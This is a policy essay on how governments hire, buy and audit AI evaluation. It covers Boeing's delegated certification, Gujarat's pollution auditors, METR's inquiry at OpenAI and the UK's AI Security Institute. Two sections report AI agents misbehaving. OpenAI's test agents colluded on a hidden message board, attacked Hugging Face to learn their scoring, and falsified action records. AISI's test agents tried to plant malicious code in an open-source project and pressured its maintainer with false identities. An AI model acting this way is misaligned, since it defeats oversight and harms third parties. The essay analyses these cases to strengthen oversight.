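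The United States dismissed many of its in-house technologists in early 2025. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, more than 20 staff resigned from the US Digital Service within about a month and the government fired another 40. It also dismissed everyone at 18F, a team that built software for agencies and taught them how to hire and supervise suppliers. Losing 18F therefore reduced what the government could build for itself and made it harder for agencies to buy well.

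A software error in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows why this expertise is useful. In 2023 the software in 29 states and Washington, DC, was checking eligibility by household instead of by person. About 500,000 people, most of them children, temporarily lost coverage. The article argues that agencies miss such mistakes partly because nobody on their staff can read the code. It was written by people who do this kind of work and want governments to hire more of them, but the Medicaid example supports their case.

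It is unclear how many AI specialists the federal government lost. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that many had joined recently, which made them easier to dismiss. Between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 job listings that specified AI skills in 2024 alone. The new US Tech Force programme recruits technologists for two years at a time, which brings in current skills but does less to build long-term knowledge.

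Contractors build much of the government's AI. Agencies explain how the AI was developed for fewer than half of the uses they report. Among those, contractors worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses, while projects not yet deployed were split about evenly between in-house teams and contractors. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or may still need contractors to turn a prototype into a working service.

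### When buying is better

Governments can also fail when they do the work themselves. When HMRC centralised its databases for collecting income tax from wages, the resulting problems disrupted service, and HMRC blamed its own processes, not its suppliers. The American agency with the advertising campaign tried to build its own data system, but its staff lacked the training, and some records were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

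A state gains little by building things that many firms already sell. When HMRC left the Aspire contract, it again bought desktop computing, printing and scanning, videoconferencing, cloud infrastructure and its wide area network from outside firms. It brought the handling of tax compliance cases and its digital operations in-house. A printing service was easier to specify, and to buy from another firm, than a system that had to keep up with changes in tax law. HMRC did not follow this rule consistently, since it also took messaging in-house.

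Buying a standard product also works only if the state is willing to use it in a standard way. A review commissioned after Canada launched its Phoenix pay system concluded that the government should have simplified its pay rules first. Without that change, an in-house team would have had to program the same 80,000 rules.

### Who owns the tests

A government that buys AI evaluations could come to depend on a supplier's tests, testing software or archive of past results. The tests include the tasks and the code that scores the answers. The testing software connects a model to those tasks, gives it tools and records what it does. The archive contains the scores and, more importantly, the full transcripts.

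Lock-in to a test suite may not last long, because the tests become too easy for new models within a year or so. But a supplier that owns a held-out test could also sell it to the AI companies whose models the government wants to examine, so the contract would have to forbid this.

The testing software is likely to stay in use for longer. If it works only with the supplier's own tests, a government that wants tests from a rival may have to pay for new software as well. AISI's open-source testing framework, Inspect, is one alternative. A government could require its suppliers to write tests for a common framework like this, so that its own staff or another firm could run them.

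An archive of past evaluations may be impossible to replace, because AI companies withdraw old models and a new supplier can't always rerun last year's tests to measure how much the latest model has improved. A government should therefore receive every transcript, along with the prompts, settings and token budget, as soon as each evaluation ends. If it waits until the contract expires, the supplier will have little reason to help. Ownership of evaluation tools is also an issue in the European Union's tender for AI testing.

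Before changing suppliers, a government could have the old and new firms test the same model, much as Gartner wanted Canada to run its two pay systems in parallel. If their scores differed, the government would need to find out whether one firm had better tests or had put more effort into elicitation. To prepare, its own staff could try once a year to reproduce a published result using a supplier's test suite, without the supplier's help. If they couldn't, the government would learn that it was locked in while it still had time to act.

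## Checks carried out or paid for by the company being checked

Some regulators rely on inspectors who work for the company they inspect, or on auditors whom the company hires. This saves public money and uses the company's knowledge of its own product, but it gives these inspectors and auditors a reason to keep the company happy. American aircraft certification went badly wrong under such an arrangement. In India, an experiment with pollution auditors found a way to make private checks much more honest.

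### Boeing engineers acting for the regulator

Airlines in the United States can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers do part of this work. It used to appoint them individually, and they reported to its own specialists. In 2009 it gave these powers to a unit inside Boeing instead. Boeing chose, paid and managed the engineers, who approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

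The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

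MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed two different kinds of reading before it would act, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did not fully update the certification papers to reflect this change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that those papers never assessed MCAS as a complete system. The FAA knew MCAS existed, but separate groups of officials received information about it in fragments, so they had trouble seeing how much the change mattered.

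In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four Boeing engineers authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, on the day Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS, one of its senior pilots asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing that MCAS had been strengthened.

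### Forty-five officials and 1,500 Boeing staff

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500. A large gap is normal when a regulator delegates most of the work, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the office was too small. The stronger evidence is the international experts' finding that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. According to AIN (2019), this and the agency's "limited involvement" left it unable to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify the system.

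The Joint Authorities Technical Review also judged that an FAA specialist who understood Boeing's new use of the stabiliser would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. This judgement came after the crashes, but it identifies a specific step that more knowledgeable staff would have taken.

The delegated engineers were also under pressure. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other Boeing aircraft issues after the company objected. More specialists would not have helped in those cases. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the investigation's report, but the international panel also found evidence of undue pressure on the delegated engineers.

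### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer selects for delegated work, and it assigns them advisers from its own staff. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, it has to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and penalises managers who interfere with delegated engineers.

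These changes did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

Congress left most delegation in place because the FAA could not easily replace it. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending the existing system, and his estimate covered routine approvals as well as risky new features. But the agency would have struggled to recruit even half that many aircraft engineers.

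The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Since 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing have issued these certificates in alternate weeks, which gives FAA inspectors more time to watch production. Sharing this task is much safer than sharing approval of a new flight-control system, because the FAA has already approved the design and can compare Boeing's results with its own.

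### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

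The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
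- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The many auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

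The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the large differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could close a factory that greatly exceeded the limits. Better audits might have changed little without the threat of closure.

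The experiment tested all the changes together, so its results don't show how much the repeat measurements contributed. But only the repeat measurements could reveal whether an auditor had invented a reading, and the accuracy bonus depended on them. A regulator that copied the random assignment but skipped the repeat measurements would be using a system the experiment did not test.

Increasing state inspections alone had less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment in which the same four researchers doubled the rate at which Gujarat's regulator inspected some factories. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. The state's technical staff seem to have been more useful for checking auditors than for making extra random inspections.

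### How often a regulator has to re-check

Some simple arithmetic helps explain why random assignment and re-checks work well together. Suppose that an auditor who reports a failure has a chance q of losing the client, whose future business is worth F. An auditor who falsely reports a pass has a chance p of getting caught, which would cost L, for example through the loss of a licence. Honesty pays when

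pL ≥ qF

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $4 million, q is 0.5 and L is $10 million. The regulator then has to catch at least one false pass in five. If it repeats 20% of the audits but its testers spot only half the false passes among them, p is 0.1 and lying is still profitable.

Random assignment reduces q to zero if the company has no say in who gets future work. Even a small chance of getting caught is then enough to deter lying. But even when a neutral party pays the auditor, the auditor can still save money by measuring badly or not at all if nobody re-checks the work.

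AI audits would be harder to re-check than factory audits. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, although these change from day to day. A second team testing an AI model might get a higher score because it was better at eliciting the model's capabilities, even if the first team had worked honestly. Assigning auditors at random would also achieve less if only three or four firms could audit a frontier model, since a company would soon know them all.

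### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

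OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a hidden message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, often because their tasks were impossible, and they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments.

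The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and at first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search.

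OpenAI nevertheless set the limits of the inquiry. The dates it chose excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and hidden message boards that agents had used during training since May. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, or whether its planned fixes would work.

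According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators could do neither at OpenAI. An unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The investigators did get long transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

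The investigators had so much material to get through that they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. A state investigator with only six days would have faced the same problem, but one with more time and its own computers could have compared several companies' models.

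METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. For example, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The published report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That statement is a useful safeguard because OpenAI would have found it awkward to force METR to drop it.

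An auditor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive without any AI company's fees. But it still needs companies to invite it back. Its investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. In the arithmetic above, q can be well above zero even when the company pays nothing, because the auditor can still lose access.

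Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no public body could have conducted the inquiry instead, because no American agency had both the legal mandate and the expertise. They also argued that outsiders had examined the incident only with OpenAI's consent. A letter of 9 September, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information.

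### The dispute over contacts with METR

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he says that talking to METR was his job and claims OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR.

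OpenAI gives a different account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

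In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the inquiry during the inquiry. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. It did not end the work. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, OpenAI included METR among four organisations in a pilot programme for assessors based inside the company, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

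The terms of that access are still in dispute. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

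Outside investigators need both documents and employees who will explain how a dataset was put together or mention that another one exists. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure of the rules may say less. Clear written rules would help, as would legal protection for employees who answer an auditor's questions.

### Laws that require an audit

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to make outside checks compulsory. Large frontier developers will need annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unless the rules provide otherwise, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The value of these audits will therefore depend heavily on how strictly the state defines independence and whether anyone repeats a sample of the work.

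The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage, then again every six months. The auditor would check whether the company was following its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

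The head of the US government's AI testing centre would license the auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and receive their reports. Companies would have to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Auditors would have to disclose in their reports any significant limits a company imposed. Licensed auditors could demand the kind of access that METR had to negotiate for, and a company that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day.

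The draft has weaknesses too. The company would choose its auditor from the licensed firms and presumably pay for the audit, although the draft does not specify who pays. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The testing centre could order another audit to reproduce a result, but the company would obtain that audit too, and the draft does not require it to use a different firm. The draft protects whistleblowers who report to regulators, police, Congress or their own managers, but it does not list the licensed auditors among those recipients.

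The draft would also protect an auditor from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so the main penalty for a careless audit would be the loss of its licence. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and rival auditors would have little chance of finding mistakes. In the arithmetic above, L would be the value of the licence, and p would depend almost entirely on the testing centre. The audit rules would expire after three years, leaving about two years of audits to learn from. The bill had not been formally introduced when Transformer described it. In July, another group of House members proposed security audits by government-accredited firms.

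The federal draft resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies should not regulate themselves. In their scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would meet it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fail.

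Such a market could attract testers who wouldn't work for a civil service salary, and give them a reason to keep improving their tests. But AI companies might prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on government oversight to prevent it. Clark's company would be a customer in this market, which is a reason to look closely at how strong that oversight would be.

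*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models different ways a government could pay private regulators. It finds that paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adapt to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators then have less reason to improve their methods. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The result comes from a mathematical model, not a real market, and the recommended scheme requires a government that can discover what a specialist firm missed.

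| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | Boeing | The FAA |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, through occasional inspections |
| Gujarat's experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Independent technical staff, on a random sample |
| METR's inquiry | OpenAI | METR, with free model access from OpenAI | No outside body |
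| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, unless rules provide otherwise | The developer, unless rules provide otherwise | Depends on how the state enforces the law |
| The federal draft | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | The testing centre can order another audit |
| Regulatory markets | The AI company, from a licensed list | The AI company | The government |

A government could combine the federal draft's access rights with Gujarat's method of payment. AI companies would pay a levy into a central pool, and the testing centre would assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests with its own staff. Companies could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The centre would need enough skilled testers to repeat the tests, and the legal right to run the same model the auditor had tested.

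## The United Kingdom's in-house AI evaluators

Britain already employs testers who could repeat an auditor's work. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit that November. According to AISI, the aim was to have technical experts on AI inside government. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does research and testing, but has no regulatory powers.

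### Hiring outside the usual rules

Civil service jobs normally go to open competition, which is much slower than the hiring AI researchers expect. In their industry, people often start work a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can legally grant exceptions when the service needs them. In 2024 AISI asked it for help, and the two piloted "class approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for an agreed type of role, provided it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reported back to the Commission. The Commission later raised the number of people AISI could hire this way and extended the approach to other organisations.

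AISI probably still can't hire anyone in a week. Applicants for one post in August 2026 faced a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews, and then needed security clearance.

Some of the posts are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing with approval for 24 months. Short appointments bring in people with current skills, but AISI then has to keep passing on knowledge of how it built its older tests. The US Coast Guard had a similar problem when officers moved on.

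The AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays more than the usual civil service scales allow. HM Revenue & Customs paid above those scales through a separate company, while AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary. AISI's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives the pay at each level. In June 2026 AISI also advertised two leadership posts, *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*.

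| Post | Advertised salary | Technical allowance within it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| Level 7 | £145,000 | £70,395 |
| Director | £100,000–£162,500 | Not listed |
| Chief Research Officer | £230,000–£240,000 | Not listed |

The Chief Research Officer leads AISI jointly with the Director but earns at least £67,500 more. The government evidently thinks it has to pay more for a leading AI researcher than for a senior manager. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI pays less than the private sector.

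It offers other rewards instead, including the chance to publish research and work on models before their release. In Hart and colleagues' model, public employees have weak incentives to innovate. But a tester who publishes a new method under her own name keeps the reputation it earns, which should strengthen her incentive to improve the tests.

### What the money pays for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Transformer estimates that this funding is almost six times that of AISI's American counterpart.

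Testers' pay accounts for only part of AISI's budget. A hundred testers on the top technical salary of £145,000 would cost about £17 million with pension contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, and most earn less. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, grants, outside contracts and running costs.

AISI's funding could soon rise. DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for it over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. This is slightly less than AISI's own figure, though the two may not cover the same spending. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If that money covers the same four years, the average will rise to £90 million a year. AISI also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, which matters because it thinks the most informative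 tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

### Flaws found, tools shared and advice given

By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. The companies' reports are better evidence, because ministers want to show that AISI's funding was well spent. But companies may also like to advertise that a government has tested their models, and a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how much safer a model became after they were fixed.

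AISI also tests whether models behave as their developers intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe methods for doing this, which they tried on four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another AISI team compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. It reports that in cyber tests, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI can test open-weight models without any company's permission, so this work would continue even if every company stopped cooperating.

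Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use AISI's testing software, Inspect, including some in the United States. By giving Inspect away, AISI made it easier for other bodies to check its tests and helped create a group of potential recruits and suppliers who already know its tools. A private firm would have less reason to do this, because its rivals would gain too.

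The advice AISI gives inside government is harder to assess because most of it is confidential. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which issued advice after the Zero Energy result. AISI can also contact the prime minister directly. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

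The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI had warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham then announced four principles, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. He said the announcement had come from AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so it is impossible to tell how much AISI's advice changed. But the letter reached the person in charge within a day, whereas warnings about Canada's Phoenix pay system never reached the deputy minister.

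For a long time this route depended partly on Jade Leung, who helped build AISI and was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The November letter suggests that AISI could still get the prime minister's attention without her in those posts.

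### Buying research from a position of knowledge

AISI also pays outsiders for some of its work. In July 2025 it hired Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research organisation, to research and evaluate models' cyber abilities and capacity to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the official notice, gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value (wider benefits to society).

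Incomplete-contract theory supports putting that much weight on quality, because the notice calls for "high quality research and evaluations" without defining them. A supplier chosen mainly on price would have had a strong incentive to skimp on elicitation and test design.

But a high weight on quality only helps a buyer that can recognise it. Suppose an excellent team bids £2.5 million and a mediocre one bids £2 million. Points for price are inversely proportional to the price, so the cheaper bid gets all 20 and the other gets 16. An expert buyer marks the excellent team at 80% for quality and the mediocre one at 60%. A buyer without expertise can't tell them apart and gives both 70%. These figures are invented and leave out social value, on which the bids are equal.

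| | Excellent team, £2.5m | Mediocre team, £2m |
|---|---|---|
| Price points, out of 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Quality points from an expert buyer, out of 70 | 56 | 42 |
| **Expert buyer's total** | **72** | **62** |
| Quality points from a buyer without expertise, out of 70 | 49 | 49 |
| **Total from the buyer without expertise** | **65** | **69** |

The second buyer has the same official weighting but in practice chooses on price. A buyer that guesses at quality could do even worse, because the highest of 18 scores may well go to a bid it has overrated. Polished writing can also hide a weak plan from someone who has never run a cyber test.

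AISI had people who could judge the bids. Its own cyber and autonomy team builds ranges and runs tests before models are released, so it knows how long such work takes and how it tends to go wrong. AISI bought extra research in a field where it already had experts, and kept its relationships with the AI companies and its role in advising ministers. If Rethink Priorities had done poor work, AISI could have noticed and given the work to its own team or another bidder. The contract was also small enough to replace. Even if AISI had spent the whole £5 million in one year, that would have been less than 8% of its budget.

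The notice doesn't specify who owns the resulting tests and code, which would determine how easily AISI could change suppliers. It also doesn't explain why the total value is twice the initial estimate. The difference isn't necessarily a problem, though the Aspire contract also grew through work added without competition.

In October 2025, AISI also paid the French organisation SaferAI to review AISI's own methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the contract notice, records a price of £63,542.92 and a single bid. DSIT did not hold an open competition, and the only explanation in the notice is an "absence of competition for technical reasons".

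The lack of competition matters less for a one-off review than for a long contract, because AISI can go elsewhere next time, which leaves the supplier little chance of hold-up. Independence is the greater concern, because AISI chose and paid the body checking it, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and SaferAI may have hoped for more work. The review also cost less than a year's salary at the lowest level in AISI's advert, so it could hardly have repeated many of AISI's tests. It may still have helped find gaps in AISI's reasoning, but someone outside AISI, such as Parliament's auditors, would be better placed to commission a review meant to hold it to account.

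AISI also draws on outside work through grants. It has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams around the world through its Alignment Project. Staff need to understand the research well enough to choose among proposals, so grants depend on in-house expertise too.

### Access without a legal right

DSIT says AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. But AISI can't force a company to hand over a model without new legislation.

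In September 2026 the American government interrupted AISI's access to new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems first.

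The White House then changed its mind. By 11 October companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the day access was restored. That was long enough for AISI to miss its chance to test these models before their public release, despite its skilled staff and secret tests.

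A British law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would help if a company lost interest in cooperating. It would help less if the US government asked an American company not to cooperate, because the company might delay its British launch rather than defy its own government. AISI's best protection may be that companies benefit from having experts find flaws in their models for free.

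Dependence on goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to criticise a company. METR's investigators acknowledged this kind of worry after their inquiry at OpenAI. AISI has named the models that behaved badly in its tests, and there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, but outsiders can't check what it leaves out.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest it should help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. The government would then have more firms to buy from, and AISI's expertise would help other departments choose among them. But AISI could find it harder to judge a firm strictly after helping to build it up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical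 staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

### Testers who come from the companies

Several of AISI's leaders have worked for the companies whose models it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This experience is useful because someone who has trained a frontier model is more likely to know what a company could have tested and which of its claims need checking.

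Staff can also leave AISI for the AI companies, which pay well. A tester on a two-year appointment will soon need another job, so she may hesitate to report a failure by a company that might hire her, even when AISI has nothing to lose by reporting it. A government could reduce this risk by barring staff from testing a company with which they are discussing a job, and by having a second tester check important results. Long bans on joining AI companies would offer stronger protection, but they would also put off some of the people AISI most needs to hire.

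### When a government test went wrong

Cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 caused a security incident. Its investigators identified 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

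AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed system. It had also switched off the companies' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team first noticed a sign of them, unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had decided that internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live with purpose-built tools. AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because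 in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. In October, AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

AISI has introduced live monitoring and tighter network controls, and now expects staff to justify giving a model internet access. Test designers have to assume that a model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. AISI will also run extra checks to confirm that a model can solve each task in the intended way. It has begun searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

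A contractor running the tests could have made the same mistakes. AISI says its settings were common practice among evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents during their own tests. The government might also have learned of a contractor's mistakes later, or not at all if the contract did not require a report. Because it ran the tests itself, the government could stop them immediately and see the full records, but it was also directly responsible for what the agents did to members of the public.

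A state that tests dangerous abilities therefore needs people to design the tests and security staff who can watch the runs and stop them. It also needs someone else to investigate when its testers make a mistake. AISI plans to have METR review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope when AISI published its report.

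## The United States' small testing centre

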